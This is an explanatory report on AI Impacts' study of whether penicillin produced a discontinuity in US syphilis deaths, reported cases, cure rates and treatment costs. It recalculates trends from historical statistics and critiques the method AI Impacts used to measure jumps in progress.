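# Penicillin and syphilis: did a medical breakthrough create a discontinuity?

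## The question and how AI Impacts measured the answer

Penicillin was the first antibiotic. American companies learned to make it in large quantities during the Second World War, and doctors soon preferred it to every other treatment for syphilis, a sexually transmitted bacterial infection. Syphilis deaths and reported cases both fell steeply in the United States around that time, and historians of medicine generally give penicillin much of the credit. This makes penicillin a natural candidate for a technology that pushed progress well ahead of its previous trend.

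AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020) is a case study of whether penicillin produced a discontinuity in any of four measures. The researchers define a discontinuity as a data point more than ten years of progress ahead of the previous trend.

AI Impacts found no discontinuity in syphilis deaths in the United States. At no point between 1916 and 2015 was the death rate more than ten years ahead of its trend. The largest departure was about five years and came around 1940, before penicillin was available in the country. AI Impacts also found no discontinuity in reported cases, but it had much less data for them. The largest departure was four years and came in 1944, but the figures began only in 1941, so the earlier trend was based on three years of data.

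AI Impacts had no yearly figures for the other two measures and offered guesses based on the medical literature. One measure was effectiveness, the share of treated patients the drug cured. Penicillin probably brought no discontinuity in effectiveness, because doctors had reported similar cure rates for patients who completed the older treatment with arsenic and bismuth. The other was the inclusive cost of treatment, which counts the patient's time, pain and side effects as well as money. AI Impacts thought penicillin was huge progress on this measure but tentatively guessed that it was not a "large" discontinuity.

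AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) uses "large" only for jumps of at least a hundred years of progress at once, so the guess about cost leaves room for a jump of between ten and a hundred years. An earlier guess by Katja Grace fell inside that range. In *Penicillin and syphilis* (2015), the project's first look at the case, she thought the drug might have been worth "a few decades" of previous progress in reducing costs. The two negative answers from official statistics are therefore firmer and stricter than the two from the literature.

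AI Impacts is a research group that studies how artificial intelligence may develop. The group wanted to know whether AI performance is likely to leap ahead of its trend. AI Impacts argued that such a leap would be more likely to surprise people, arrive sooner than predicted and shift power abruptly. To get a rough idea of how often progress jumps, the researchers began collecting examples from past technologies. They asked the public for candidates, offering rewards of $50 to $500 according to the magazine Discover, and ended up with around ninety suggestions. They picked cases that looked likely to contain jumps, including penicillin, a drug of the 1940s. Grace admitted that the only conscious reason for choosing syphilis was that penicillin cures it, though people also considered the drug an important step forward against the disease.

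### Syphilis and the arrival of penicillin

The bacterium *Treponema pallidum* causes syphilis, which develops in four stages, according to *About Syphilis*, a fact sheet from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In the primary stage, the patient has one or more sores, usually painless, which heal in three to six weeks with or without treatment. The secondary stage typically brings a rash, sometimes with fever and swollen glands, and these symptoms also go away on their own. The latent stage that follows has no symptoms and can last for years. Most untreated people never reach the tertiary stage, which appears ten to thirty years after infection and can damage the heart, blood vessels, brain and nerves.

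Two broader terms, early and late syphilis, matter for the statistics. Early syphilis covers the primary and secondary stages and the first part of the latent stage. MSD Manuals' *Classification of Syphilis* puts the cut-off at one year after infection, but according to a 1962 review that AI Impacts quoted, American doctors put it at four. Patients mainly infect others during the primary and secondary stages, although infectious sores sometimes return in the early latent period. Late syphilis affects the heart, blood vessels or nervous system years or decades after infection. It is not contagious, but it causes most adult deaths from syphilis.

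*Trends in Deaths due to Syphilis, United States, 1968—2015* (Peterman and Kidd, 2019) describes a group of patients in Oslo who were diagnosed with syphilis between 1891 and 1910 and went untreated. Of these patients, 10.4% developed cardiovascular disease, 6.5% developed syphilis of the nervous system, and 10.8% died of the infection, some as late as forty years after catching it. Peterman and Kidd point out that a delay of ten to forty years obscures the connection between infections and deaths.

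Because of that delay, a medicine that prevented every new infection from 1944 onwards would have prevented adult deaths mostly in the 1950s, 1960s and 1970s. It could have lowered adult deaths sooner only by curing people who were already infected, before the late damage killed them. Babies are an exception, since deaths from syphilis passed on in pregnancy usually occur within a year of birth.

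Reported cases also have a timing problem. Health departments count infections in the year they find them, so a patient in the 1943 total may have caught syphilis in the 1920s. A blood-testing campaign can raise the count while the disease is becoming rarer.

The dates of penicillin's introduction are better documented. Alexander Fleming noticed its effect on bacteria in his London laboratory in 1928 but could not purify it. A team at Oxford purified it about a decade later. According to the University of Oxford's *75 years of penicillin in people*, the team's first patient, Albert Alexander, received the drug on 12 February 1941. He improved within a day. The supply ran out after five days, even though the team had been recovering penicillin from his urine, and he died on 15 March.

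The Oxford researchers then took the work to the United States. According to *The Discovery of Penicillin* (Gaynes, 2017), the country did not have enough penicillin to treat one patient in 1941, and at the end of 1942 it had enough for fewer than a hundred. By September 1943 the stock met the needs of the Allied armed forces. AI Impacts dates mass production to between 1942 and 1944.

Syphilis entered the story in 1943, when John Mahoney, Richard Arnold and Ad Harris treated four patients with early syphilis at the US Marine Hospital on Staten Island, New York. According to Time, which reported Mahoney's announcement that year, each man received an injection of 25,000 units every four hours, 48 injections in all, over eight days. The standard treatment then took eighteen months. Mahoney cautioned that nobody could call penicillin a cure until it had succeeded in a huge number of cases, and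 that such a trial would probably have to wait until after the war, because the drug was too scarce. (The team re-examined all four men after six years and, as Time later reported, pronounced them cured.)

So penicillin cannot have had much effect on syphilis among American civilians before 1944. But AI Impacts acknowledged that some supply it did not know about might have affected the 1943 case figures.

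### How to calculate the size of a jump

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the procedure the group had settled on by December 2019. It involves more judgement than its final formula suggests.

Researchers first choose one of the many ways to measure a technology. A new cotton gin, for example, might change the weight of cotton a worker cleans in a day, the cost of cleaned cotton or the number of injuries. A jump in one measure can occur without a jump in the others. In practice, the choice depended heavily on which figures the researchers could find.

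They then decided which points in the series to test. A point needed at least two earlier ones, since a single value has no trend. For each tested point, a researcher looked at the data up to that date and judged whether the trend was linear (the same amount of progress each year) or exponential (the same percentage each year). The group tended to treat a series as linear if it did not curve upwards, and as exponential if the case was ambiguous. It did not usually search for better-fitting curves.

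The researcher next chooses a baseline, the stretch of earlier data that represents the trend. It can start partway through the series. If a measure was flat from 1900 to 1967 and then began changing quickly, a researcher testing the 1992 value might start the baseline in 1967. The previous rate is the average yearly progress between the first and last points of the baseline. AI Impacts uses those two points instead of a line of best fit. This keeps the arithmetic simple, but one unusual value at either end can shift the rate considerably.

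The last step converts the new progress into years:

**size = (new value − last value) / previous rate − years elapsed**

In AI Impacts' example, a measure had been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 units five years ago. A new development has now raised it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the previous rate, but it took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

Subtracting the elapsed years keeps catch-up progress from counting as a discontinuity. If a measure stalls for a century and then makes up all the expected progress at once, it has only returned to its old trend, so the result is zero.

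For an exponential trend, the same calculation uses logarithms, so that equal percentage changes count as equal progress. If the measure stands at 600 and has been growing by a third of one percent a year, which is also 2 units in the first year, it would need about 86 years to reach 800 at that pace. The discontinuity would then be about 81 years instead of 95. For deaths, where progress means a fall, the change and the previous rate are both negative, so the signs cancel.

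AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large, and uses "substantial" for both. If the earlier data are sparse or erratic, a new point can land decades away from the estimated trend without being surprising. A researcher therefore also judged whether each discontinuity clearly departed from an established trend. The group called those that did "robust", a label that has no numerical test.

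Another rule covers trends that speed up. After a single fast point, the researchers still expect something close to the old rate. If a second fast point follows, they accept that the trend has changed and start a new baseline at the third. Later points must beat the faster trend to count as discontinuities.

### What the method detects and what it misses

The formula detects a sudden jump in level but can miss a lasting change in growth rate, even one that ends up mattering more. For example, two invented series both start at 0 and rise by 1 unit a year for twenty years. In year 21, the first jumps by 21 units and then goes back to rising by 1 unit a year. The second rises by 5 units a year from year 21 onwards.

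| Year | One-off jump: value | Years ahead of trend | Faster growth: value | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 21 | 41 | 20 | 25 | 4 |
| 22 | 42 | 0 | 30 | about 3 |
| 25 | 45 | 0 | 45 | 0 |

In year 21, the first series makes 21 years of progress, a discontinuity of 20 years. The second makes 5 years of progress, putting it only 4 years ahead of the trend. Its next departure from the trend is slightly smaller because the fast year has raised the average. From year 23, the researchers would treat 5 units a year as the normal rate and find no further departures.

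By year 25 both series stand at 45, a value the old trend would have reached in year 45. The second series then overtakes the first for good, but the method counts a discontinuity only in the first. Grace (2020) described a real case like the second in land speed records, where the rate of progress changed suddenly and greatly but no single record was far enough from the running average to count.

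The spacing of the data also affects the result. Suppose someone had measured the second series only every five years. The value would rise from 20 in year 20 to 45 in year 25, which is 25 years of progress in 5 years, so the same steady climb would count as a 20-year discontinuity. The ten-year threshold is much harder to pass with yearly data, because a single year has to contain more than eleven years' worth of progress at the previous rate. A drug that made deaths fall five times as fast as before would not pass, even if they kept falling at that pace until hardly any were left.

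When a measure cannot go below zero, a linear trend also limits how much progress a treatment can show. If a disease kills 12 people per 100,000 each year and that rate is falling linearly by 1.5 a year, a perfect cure that ended every death within one year would deliver 12 / 1.5 = 8 years of progress, or 7 years beyond the trend after subtracting the year that passed. No treatment could produce a discontinuity in that series. An exponential trend removes the limit because a steady percentage decline never reaches zero. The judgement about the trend's shape can therefore determine the answer regardless of the drug's effect.

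## What happened to syphilis deaths and reported cases

AI Impacts read most of its death rates off a graph in Armstrong, Conn and Pinner's *Trends in Infectious Disease Mortality in the United States* (1999). Syphilis deaths on that graph are indistinguishable from zero after the mid-1960s, so for later years AI Impacts divided Peterman and Kidd's death counts by the population. AI Impacts dates these later rates from 1957, although Peterman and Kidd's counts start in 1968, but the mismatch does not affect the 1940s. The five-year departure that AI Impacts found around 1940 came two years before the United States had made enough penicillin to treat ten patients.

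The U.S. Census Bureau's 1975 reference volume, *Historical Statistics of the United States*, lists the official rates by year. The percentages below are this report's own calculations from those rates.

| Period | Deaths per 100,000 people | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1917 to 1938 | 19.1 to 15.9 | 0.9% |
| 1938 to 1943 | 15.9 to 12.1 | 5% |
| 1943 to 1948 | 12.1 to 8.0 | 8% |
| 1948 to 1949 | 8.0 to 5.8 | 28% |
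| 1949 to 1955 | 5.8 to 2.3 | 14% |

Syphilis deaths were barely falling before 1938. The decline then sped up, about five years before penicillin could have had much effect on American civilians, and was faster still once the drug arrived. This looks like a change in growth rate, which AI Impacts' method can easily miss.

### How the baseline changes the answer

The death rate first fell quickly in 1939, from 15.9 to 15.0. Whether that counts as a discontinuity depends on where the baseline starts. From 1917 to 1938 the rate fell by 3.2 over 21 years, or 0.152 a year. At that pace, the 1939 drop of 0.9 would have taken 5.9 years. It happened in one, which puts it 4.9 years ahead of the trend, close to AI Impacts' figure. If the baseline starts in 1919 instead, the rate fell by only 0.3 over the 19 years to 1938, and the 1939 drop is 56 years ahead.

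| Baseline starts in | Death rate that year | Previous rate (fall per year) | 1939 is ahead of trend by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1917 | 19.1 | 0.152 | 4.9 years |
| 1918 | 18.7 | 0.140 | 5.4 years |
| 1919 | 16.2 | 0.016 | 56 years |
| 1920 | 16.5 | 0.033 | 26 years |
| 1921 | 17.5 | 0.094 | 8.6 years |

These results are also new calculations from the Census rates, and they assume a linear trend. A baseline starting in 1930 gives no usable result because the death rate rose slightly between 1930 and 1938.

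The 1917 start is easier to defend than the 1919 one. The rate was unusually low in 1919 and was back at 18.0 by 1922, and one unusual year can strongly affect a method that uses only the two ends of the baseline. But the early figures are uncertain in any case, because before 1933 they covered only the states that met the federal standard for registering deaths. Those states held about 68% of the population in 1917 and 80% in 1919, so part of the change between those two years may come from adding new states. AI Impacts' conclusion that no year was more than ten years ahead is reasonable, but a careful analyst could reach a different one.

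Penicillin cannot explain the 1939 result, whichever baseline is used. The relevant years for the drug are 1944 onwards, when the results depend less on the baseline. No year from 1944 to 1948 was more than about seven years ahead of the trend, whether the baseline starts in 1917 or 1919 and whether the trend is linear or exponential. The largest jump was in 1946, when the rate fell from 10.6 to 9.3.

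It would have been hard for penicillin to do better on this measure. To be more than ten years ahead of the trend from a 1917 baseline, the death rate had to fall from 12.1 to about 9.1 in 1944. With a baseline starting in 1938, when the decline sped up, it had to fall to about 3.7. Killing the bacteria also does not repair arteries that an old infection has already damaged.

### The drop in 1949

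The steepest single fall, from 8.0 to 5.8, came in 1949. It was 5.1 years ahead of a linear trend from 1917, slightly more than the 1939 fall, and 10.5 years ahead of an exponential trend from 1917, which passes AI Impacts' threshold. If the baseline starts in 1938, as AI Impacts' rule for trends that speed up would suggest, the 1949 fall was between two and four years ahead.

Much of this fall was probably due to changes in how deaths were classified. In 1949 the United States adopted a new revision of the international list of causes of death. It also changed how a single cause was chosen when a death certificate listed several. Officials had previously applied fixed rules from a manual, but from 1949 the certifying doctor had to indicate the underlying cause. According to the U.S. Census Bureau, these changes and later revisions of the list introduced "rather serious breaks in statistical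 continuity".

Other diseases give an idea of how much changes in the classification of deaths could affect the figures. In *Age-adjusted death rates for selected causes by race and sex*, the National Center for Health Statistics adjusted old death rates for the age of the population. The adjusted rate for diabetes had stayed between about 36 and 41 per 100,000 for ten years, then dropped from 37.9 to 23.9 in 1949. Deaths from cardiovascular disease rose by 9% in the same year. A patient with both syphilis and heart disease could easily have moved from one category to the other.

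None of these sources isolates the new classification's effect on syphilis deaths, but a rough estimate is possible. The recorded death rate fell by 2.2 in 1949, to 5.8. If it had kept falling at the 1943–48 pace, it would have been about 7.4, and at the faster 1949–55 pace, about 6.9. So roughly half to 70% of the drop is beyond what these trends would predict. The new classification is the likely explanation for that excess, though a real improvement could account for some of it.

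The year 1939 has the same problem, because the previous revision of the list took effect then. The two years with the largest departures from the linear trend starting in 1917 were therefore both years when officials changed how they classified deaths. But reclassification can hardly explain the whole decline. The rate kept falling after 1939, to 12.2 by 1942, and again after 1949. Autopsies also suggest a real change. Peterman and Kidd cite a Philadelphia hospital where 6.9% of 15,000 autopsies between 1927 and 1937 found syphilis of the heart or blood vessels. At a Brooklyn hospital between 1950 and 1960, 0.8% of about 13,000 autopsies found syphilitic disease of the aorta. The gap is large, though the comparison is loose because the hospitals and exact diagnoses differ.

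### Reported cases

AI Impacts found that total cases fell by around 80% over fifteen years. It again worked from a graph, this one by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). CDC's *Cases of sexually transmitted diseases reported by state health departments* gives the underlying numbers and separates them by stage of the disease.

| Year | All reported cases | Primary and secondary | Late and late latent |
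|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 485,560 | 68,231 | 202,984 |
| 1942 | 479,601 | 75,312 | 202,064 |
| 1943 | 575,593 | 82,204 | 251,958 |
| 1944 | 467,755 | 78,443 | 202,848 |
| 1945 | 359,114 | 77,007 | 142,187 |
| 1946 | 363,647 | 94,957 | 125,248 |
| 1947 | 355,592 | 93,545 | 122,089 |
| 1948 | 314,313 | 68,174 | 123,312 |
| 1949 | 256,463 | 41,942 | 116,397 |
| 1950 | 217,558 | 23,939 | 113,569 |
| 1951 | 174,924 | 14,485 | 98,311 |

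Reported syphilis cases did fall by about 80%, from 575,593 in 1943 to 113,884 in 1958. The four-year departure from trend that AI Impacts found for 1944 is much harder to interpret.

Until 1946 the reporting year ended on 30 June, so "1944" ran from July 1943 to June 1944. Penicillin could not have had much effect on civilians in the first half of that period, but reported cases fell by 107,838 over the twelve months, so most of the fall must have had another cause.

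The earlier trend was also going the wrong way, with cases rising by an average of 45,017 a year between 1941 and 1943. In AI Impacts' formula, a fall of 107,838 divided by a rise of 45,017 a year gives −2.4, and subtracting the elapsed year gives −3.4. A negative result normally means that progress lagged behind the trend, but cases had just fallen by nearly a fifth.

By June 1944 cases were only a little below their 1941 level, having fallen by an average of 5,935 a year. They fell by another 108,641 over the next year, which puts 1945 about 17 years ahead of trend. Measured in cases per 100,000 people, 1945 is roughly 850 years ahead, because that rate had moved only from 368.2 to 367.9 in three years. These enormous apparent discontinuities result from dividing by a previous rate of change close to zero, although they occur at about the right time for penicillin. AI Impacts reported no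 such discontinuity, and its researchers would have had no reason to call one robust, since three erratic years do not establish a trend.

The Census volume has earlier data, in a series that starts in 1919. Brian Blood's transcription of the series matches CDC's figures exactly for 1941 to 1946. In it, the rate rose from 113.2 per 100,000 in 1919 to 212.6 in 1936 and 264.3 in 1937, then jumped by 41% to 372.0 in 1938. It stayed near that level until 1943, when it jumped again to 447.0.

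Reported cases had been rising for more than two decades, so the longer series gives no earlier rate of improvement to compare with the four-year figure. Wider testing helps to explain the numbers. Cases jumped in 1938, when a national testing campaign began, and wartime blood tests of military recruits would also have detected old infections.

The breakdown by stage fits this explanation. Total reported cases fell by 216,479 between 1943 and 1945. Late and late latent infections accounted for about half of that drop, while primary and secondary syphilis, the stages that best reflect recent infection, accounted for about 2%. A better drug does not quickly reduce reports of old infections, because a doctor usually has to find an old infection before treating it, and finding it adds to the count. The count would fall right away if few undiscovered infections were left or if less effort went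 into finding them.

Primary and secondary cases, by contrast, dipped slightly in 1944 and 1945, then climbed to 94,957 in 1946, well after penicillin had entered use. The return of millions of servicemen may have contributed to this peak. Cases then fell by 27% in 1948, 38% in 1949, 43% in 1950 and 39% in 1951. By 1955 there were 6,454, a drop of 93% in eight years.

This is the most impressive decline in any of the series, but the formula gives little or no discontinuity for it. For 1948, the result is negative and meaningless, as before, because the previous trend was still upward. In 1949 cases fell by about 26,000, almost the same number as the year before, so there was practically no departure from a baseline starting in 1947.

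### Why syphilis declined

Deaths began to fall faster around 1939, before penicillin was in use, but new infections collapsed only after 1947, so any explanation has to account for both changes.

The only other cause AI Impacts knew of for the earlier change was a campaign launched in 1938 by Thomas Parran, the US Surgeon General. It combined public education, blood tests and treatment with a national network of clinics. The timing fits well, since reported cases rose sharply in the year the campaign began and deaths started falling the year after. The clinics also had a working treatment, arsenic and bismuth.

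But the speed of the decline is hard to explain. Late syphilis takes so long to kill that the campaign could have reduced deaths by 1939 or 1940 only by treating people who were already infected or by protecting babies. AI Impacts called the early decline "strange" and said it might have misunderstood something. The 1939 change in classification may account for some of the first year's drop.

Deaths from other infections were also falling quickly. Armstrong and colleagues found that the death rate from infectious diseases as a whole fell by 8.2% a year between 1938 and 1952, an unusually rapid decline for the century. Syphilis deaths fell by about 10% a year over the same period, and the 1949 reclassification inflates that figure. So some of the fall in syphilis deaths may have come from changes that helped patients with many diseases.

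Penicillin more plausibly explains the declines that followed. Early syphilis fell by more than 90% while the drug was replacing the older treatments. The death rate also fell far below its earlier trend. At the 1938–43 pace of decline, it would have been about 6.3 per 100,000 in 1955. The recorded rate was 2.3, or closer to 3 after roughly adjusting for the reclassification. This comparison cannot separate penicillin's effect from the continuing effects of Parran's campaign, but it shows how much progress the ten-year test leaves out.

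New infections peaked around 1946. Late disease takes years to develop, so without effective treatment it should have become more common from the mid-1950s onwards, but it did not. Peterman and Kidd mention that doctors had predicted a rise in syphilis of the nervous system from infections caught during the Second World War, and that this rise did not happen. They attribute the rapid fall in adult deaths up to 1980 partly to the drop in infections decades earlier and partly to penicillin stopping existing infections from progressing.

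Some of those cures may have been accidental. A patient who took antibiotics for another illness could have been cured of undiagnosed syphilis that never appeared in the case figures. Peterman and Kidd suggest that this might help to explain why deaths from cardiovascular syphilis fell from 338 in 1968 to 3 in 2015, while deaths from syphilis of the nervous system fell only from 191 to 33. The blood-brain barrier may make such accidental treatment less effective against syphilis of the nervous system.

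The bacterium may also have become less dangerous. AI Impacts mentioned this idea but saw no reason why such a change should coincide with the 1940s. Peterman and Kidd take it more seriously as an explanation for the long-term trend, because observers had said the disease was becoming milder even before penicillin. But the idea is hard to reconcile with the risk of serious harm to babies infected in pregnancy, which has not fallen. About two-thirds of pregnancies in women with untreated syphilis still go badly. Peterman and Kidd suggest that the disease may work differently in babies, or that doctors have less time to intervene. Either way, a gradual weakening of the bacterium would not produce a 93% fall in early cases within eight years.

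An effective cure may also lead some people to take more sexual risks because syphilis frightens them less. The extra infections would then hide part of the drug's benefit. CDC's figures are compatible with this but do not prove it, because changes in contraception, social attitudes and testing could also have raised reported cases. Primary and secondary syphilis rose from 6,392 cases in 1956 to 23,338 in 1965, and gonorrhoea, which penicillin also treated, rose from about 214,000 cases in 1957 to nearly a million in 1975. Deaths from syphilis nevertheless fell from 2.3 to 1.1 per 100,000 between 1956 and 1965.

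## Was penicillin a better treatment than the drugs before it?

A drug can be far better than its predecessors without suddenly changing national figures, because factories need time to produce it and clinics need time to adopt it. AI Impacts therefore separately compared penicillin's cure rate and inclusive cost with those of earlier drugs.

### Mercury and Salvarsan

European doctors were using mercury against syphilis by the early sixteenth century. They rubbed it into the skin as an ointment, sometimes keeping the patient in a heated room for long periods. From the late eighteenth century they increasingly gave it by mouth or as an enema. The historian John Parascandola, in *From Mercury to Miracle Drugs*, lists shaking, paralysis and lost teeth among the effects of an overdose. Ayres (1902), in *The Treatment of Syphilis*, saw no hope of eradicating the disease unless the patient took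 the full dose of mercury constantly for about three years.

Specialists disagreed about how well mercury worked. In a 1943 review reprinted in the Office of War Information's *Syphilis* (1945), John Stokes, Herman Beerman and Virgene Wammock thought that the milder and more popular forms of mercury had little effect on the disease. But in *The Employment of Arsacetin (Ehrlich) in the Treatment of Syphilis*, Neisser (1909) called mercury a true remedy that could destroy the germ. His evidence was that organs from untreated monkeys almost always infected other animals, while organs from monkeys given enough mercury did not. So mercury may well have cured some people, but there is no reliable figure for how many.

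Salvarsan, an arsenic compound, was a clear advance. Sahachiro Hata, working in Paul Ehrlich's laboratory in Frankfurt, discovered in 1909 that it worked against syphilis in rabbits, and Ehrlich announced it the following year. The Berlin doctor Wilhelm Wechselmann tried it in 80 cases. In a lecture quoted in the James Lind Library's *Paul Ehrlich and studies of the effects of dyes on infectious organisms*, he reported that no known drug came close to it in clearing symptoms. Ehrlich received the Nobel Prize in 1908, before Hata's discovery, for his work on immunity. AI Impacts wrote that he won it for Salvarsan, repeating an error in the article it cited.

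Doctors at first hoped that a single arsenic injection would be enough, but it usually was not, so they lengthened the treatment. According to Stokes and colleagues, 64% of patients who had only one to four injections became infectious again, compared with 14% of those who had five to nine. Even so, the drug seems to have done much to limit the spread of syphilis. The dermatologist Josef Jadassohn collected estimates from several European countries of how much it had reduced new infections, and they ranged from 25% in Norway to 75–80% in Belgium, Sweden and Holland.

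### Arsenic with bismuth

In 1921 doctors began adding bismuth, another metal, which made the arsenic drugs more effective. The most widely accepted American schedule was a weekly injection for 68 weeks. Patients could expect nausea and headaches, and a few suffered kidney failure or hepatitis. Stokes and colleagues cite an estimate from Johns Hopkins Hospital that reasonably well-run treatment killed about one patient in 1,950. A later arsenic drug, Mapharsen, was safer.

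Many patients did not finish treatment. *Cooperative Clinical Studies of the Treatment of Syphilis in the United States*, which set out the findings of leading American clinics, recommended continuing for a year after every sign of the disease had disappeared, so patients had to keep coming in for painful injections long after they felt well. Time's *Home Treatment for Syphilis* reported that many gave up as soon as their obvious symptoms were gone.

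The British specialist R. R. Willcox wrote in a 1962 review, AI Impacts' main source on the subject, that studies had reported cure rates above 90% among patients who completed about a year of arsenic and bismuth. But he also wrote that perhaps only a quarter of patients received even the minimum curative dose.

Doctors had found one way around this problem before penicillin. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, Louis Chargin, Harold Hyman and their colleagues began testing a slow arsenic drip in 1933. Patients lay in bed on the drip for eight to twelve hours a day, and the whole treatment took five days. In one series that Stokes and colleagues describe, 81% of patients had satisfactory results after one course, and about 88% did after some had a second. But the drip killed an estimated one in every 200 to 300 patients.

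### Malaria for syphilis of the brain

Arsenic did little for patients with general paralysis, a late form of syphilis that attacks the brain and causes dementia. About 80% of untreated patients died within four years of its onset. In 1917 the Austrian psychiatrist Julius Wagner-Jauregg infected nine of these patients with malaria, hoping the fever would help. Six improved markedly, and three of those improvements lasted. The treatment spread around the world and won him the Nobel Prize in 1927.

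*Malaria therapy for neurosyphilis at Mont Park Hospital for the insane* (Clayton, 2025) describes how malaria therapy worked at one Australian hospital. The psychiatrist Reginald Ellery injected patients with blood from someone who had malaria and let them have about twelve bouts of fever above 104°F (40°C). He then stopped the malaria with quinine and gave weekly injections of an arsenic drug for about sixteen weeks.

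Ellery reported that 76% of his 90 patients improved and that none died from the malaria treatment. Clayton compared his claims with the hospital's records and found that patients had done notably worse than he said. Ellery had also largely avoided mentioning an earlier group, in which at least four patients died after receiving a dangerous strain of malaria. Some of his successes probably came from treating patients who were healthier or had milder forms of the disease. He also reported some improvement in all four patients he gave quinine without malaria. The evidence that malaria worked is therefore weak, although doctors kept using it until penicillin replaced it around 1950.

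### Did penicillin cure a larger share of patients?

The first large study of penicillin for syphilis, published in 1944 by Joseph Moore, John Mahoney and colleagues, covered 1,418 patients with early syphilis. Most received sixty injections, one every three hours for seven and a half days. The bacteria disappeared from open sores within sixty hours in every case with data. At the lowest dose, 28% of patients relapsed, compared with 2% at the highest.

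These results were very preliminary. Most patients had been followed for less than two months, and the researchers expected the final relapse rate to be four or five times as high, which would mean 8–10% at the highest dose. Willcox later gave success rates of 80–85% for a course of eight daily injections.

As AI Impacts concluded, penicillin therefore does not seem to have cured more patients than a completed course of arsenic and bismuth. The comparison may even overstate how well penicillin worked. AI Impacts' main text cites Willcox's figure of 85% for patients whose blood tests were negative eleven months after treatment. Only a footnote includes the rest of Willcox's sentence, which reports that the 85% applied before May 1944 and that the rate then fell to 60%.

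But the figures may not measure the same thing. Some patients keep testing positive for years without any other sign of disease, so a negative blood test is different from a cure. The length of follow-up also matters, since Time reported that doctors usually preferred to wait ten years before declaring a patient cured. The 90% figure also leaves out everyone who abandoned treatment, including people who stopped because the drugs made them ill.

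The mix of patients can also change the result. In a Johns Hopkins study of 551 patients, doctors cured 82% of those who started treatment at the very beginning of the disease, but only 59% of those who started in the early latent stage. Moore and colleagues also counted apparent reinfections as relapses. That could have made penicillin look worse, because a patient who finished treatment in eight days had more time to catch syphilis again than one who was still receiving arsenic. According to *Treatment of syphilis, 1989*, a literature review, the early studies are difficult to interpret because they came before modern clinical trials.

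Better data would probably not reveal a discontinuity in this measure. If arsenic and bismuth had raised the cure rate from zero to 90% between 1910 and 1943, a perfect drug could have added only ten percentage points, or less than four years of progress at the previous rate. The comparison covers only early syphilis, so it doesn't show whether penicillin was a much bigger improvement for patients with brain disease.

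### The cost to the patient

Penicillin's main advantage was that patients could complete the treatment. Willcox wrote that nearly all patients could receive a curative dose once an outpatient version became available in 1945. But AI Impacts doubted that the drop in cost was a large discontinuity, because Salvarsan had also been a huge improvement only a few decades earlier.

This argument works against a 100-year jump but not a 10-year one. The formula spreads the progress made by Salvarsan and its successors over the 33 years from 1910 to 1943. If penicillin made as much progress in one year, it would be 32 years ahead of the trend. It would need slightly more than a third of that progress to pass the 10-year threshold, and about three times as much to reach 100 years.

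The improvement was spread over several years, which makes the discontinuity in any one year smaller. Moore and colleagues considered the 1944 treatment unsuitable for mass use, because injections every three hours required a hospital bed and trained staff. The outpatient version followed a year later. Time magazine later reported on a trial of a single injection containing 45 cents' worth of penicillin, when some treatments still required as many as 100 injections.

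### A rough estimate of the jump

Counting cures per patient who starts treatment captures part of the change in inclusive cost, since patients are more likely to finish a treatment that is short and bearable. The estimates below are new calculations based mainly on Willcox's figures.

If a quarter of patients received enough arsenic and bismuth, and 90% of those were cured, the treatment cured 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225, or about 23% of the people who started it. Suppose that penicillin cured 80% and that mercury had cured nobody in 1910. Taking 1943 as the last year before penicillin and 1944 as the first year with it:

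**previous rate = 0.225 / 33 = 0.0068 a year**

**size = (0.8 − 0.225) / 0.0068 − 1 = about 83 years**

This would be a substantial discontinuity, though just short of a large one. But the inputs are weak, and reasonable changes to them lead to very different results.

| Assumption | Cured by mercury, 1910 | Cured by arsenic, 1943 | Cured by penicillin, 1944 | Size of jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
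| Starting estimate | 0% | 23% | 80% | 83 years |
| Mercury cured some patients | 10% | 23% | 80% | 151 years |
| Half of arsenic patients received enough | 0% | 45% | 80% | 25 years |
| Penicillin cured fewer patients | 0% | 23% | 60% | 54 years |
| Many patients recovered with little or no treatment | 40% | 68–75% | 80% | 4–14 years |
| The five-day drip was the previous best treatment | 0% | 81% | 80% | None |

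Probably the most serious flaw in the starting estimate is that it counts everyone who stopped arsenic early as a failure. Stokes and colleagues estimated that syphilis "cures" itself in 40% of cases and that a little treatment raises this by another 20 to 30 percentage points. On those figures, 60–70% of the patients who quit would have recovered anyway. The cure rate among everyone who started arsenic would then be 68–75%, leaving much less room for penicillin to improve on it. But recovery here may only mean escaping serious illness, and some of these patients could still have infected other people.

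The first estimate also depends on when the baseline starts. Starting it in 1500 instead of 1910 would raise the estimate from 83 years to more than 1,100, because four centuries with almost no progress would make the previous rate very low.

Judged only by cures, the five-day arsenic drip would remove the jump altogether, since it was already short enough for patients to finish and even quicker than the first penicillin treatment. But rapid arsenic treatment was dangerous, and Stokes and colleagues thought it was justified mainly by emergency or expediency. Penicillin was far safer. Many of the first 1,418 penicillin patients had a brief fever, but no reaction was serious enough for doctors to stop treatment.

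## What the case can tell forecasters of AI progress

Penicillin was one case in a larger collection. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, summarised AI Impacts' findings on 37 technological trends, or 38 by the count at the end of her article. Ten events had caused large, robust discontinuities, and 32% of the trends contained at least one. Another five events had caused moderate, robust discontinuities. A further 48 had put some trend at least ten years ahead, but the earlier data were too unclear for Grace to find these departures remarkable.

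The percentages probably overstate how often progress jumps, because AI Impacts chose trends in which people expected a jump. Grace therefore treated 32% as at best an upper limit for an arbitrary technology.

Grace's impression was that an invention's fame and its tendency to cause a jump were only loosely connected. Penicillin is her example of a famous invention with no measured jump, while nuclear weapons are her example of one that was also a big discontinuity.

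### Penicillin and nuclear weapons

Penicillin and nuclear weapons both arrived in the 1940s and came out of recent basic science. AI Impacts measured the effectiveness of explosives by how much TNT would do the same job. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half as effective as TNT to twice as effective. The nuclear weapons of 1945 were about 4,500 times as effective. By this report's calculation from those figures, effectiveness had been doubling about every 500 years, so the bomb was a jump of roughly 5,600 years of progress at the earlier rate.

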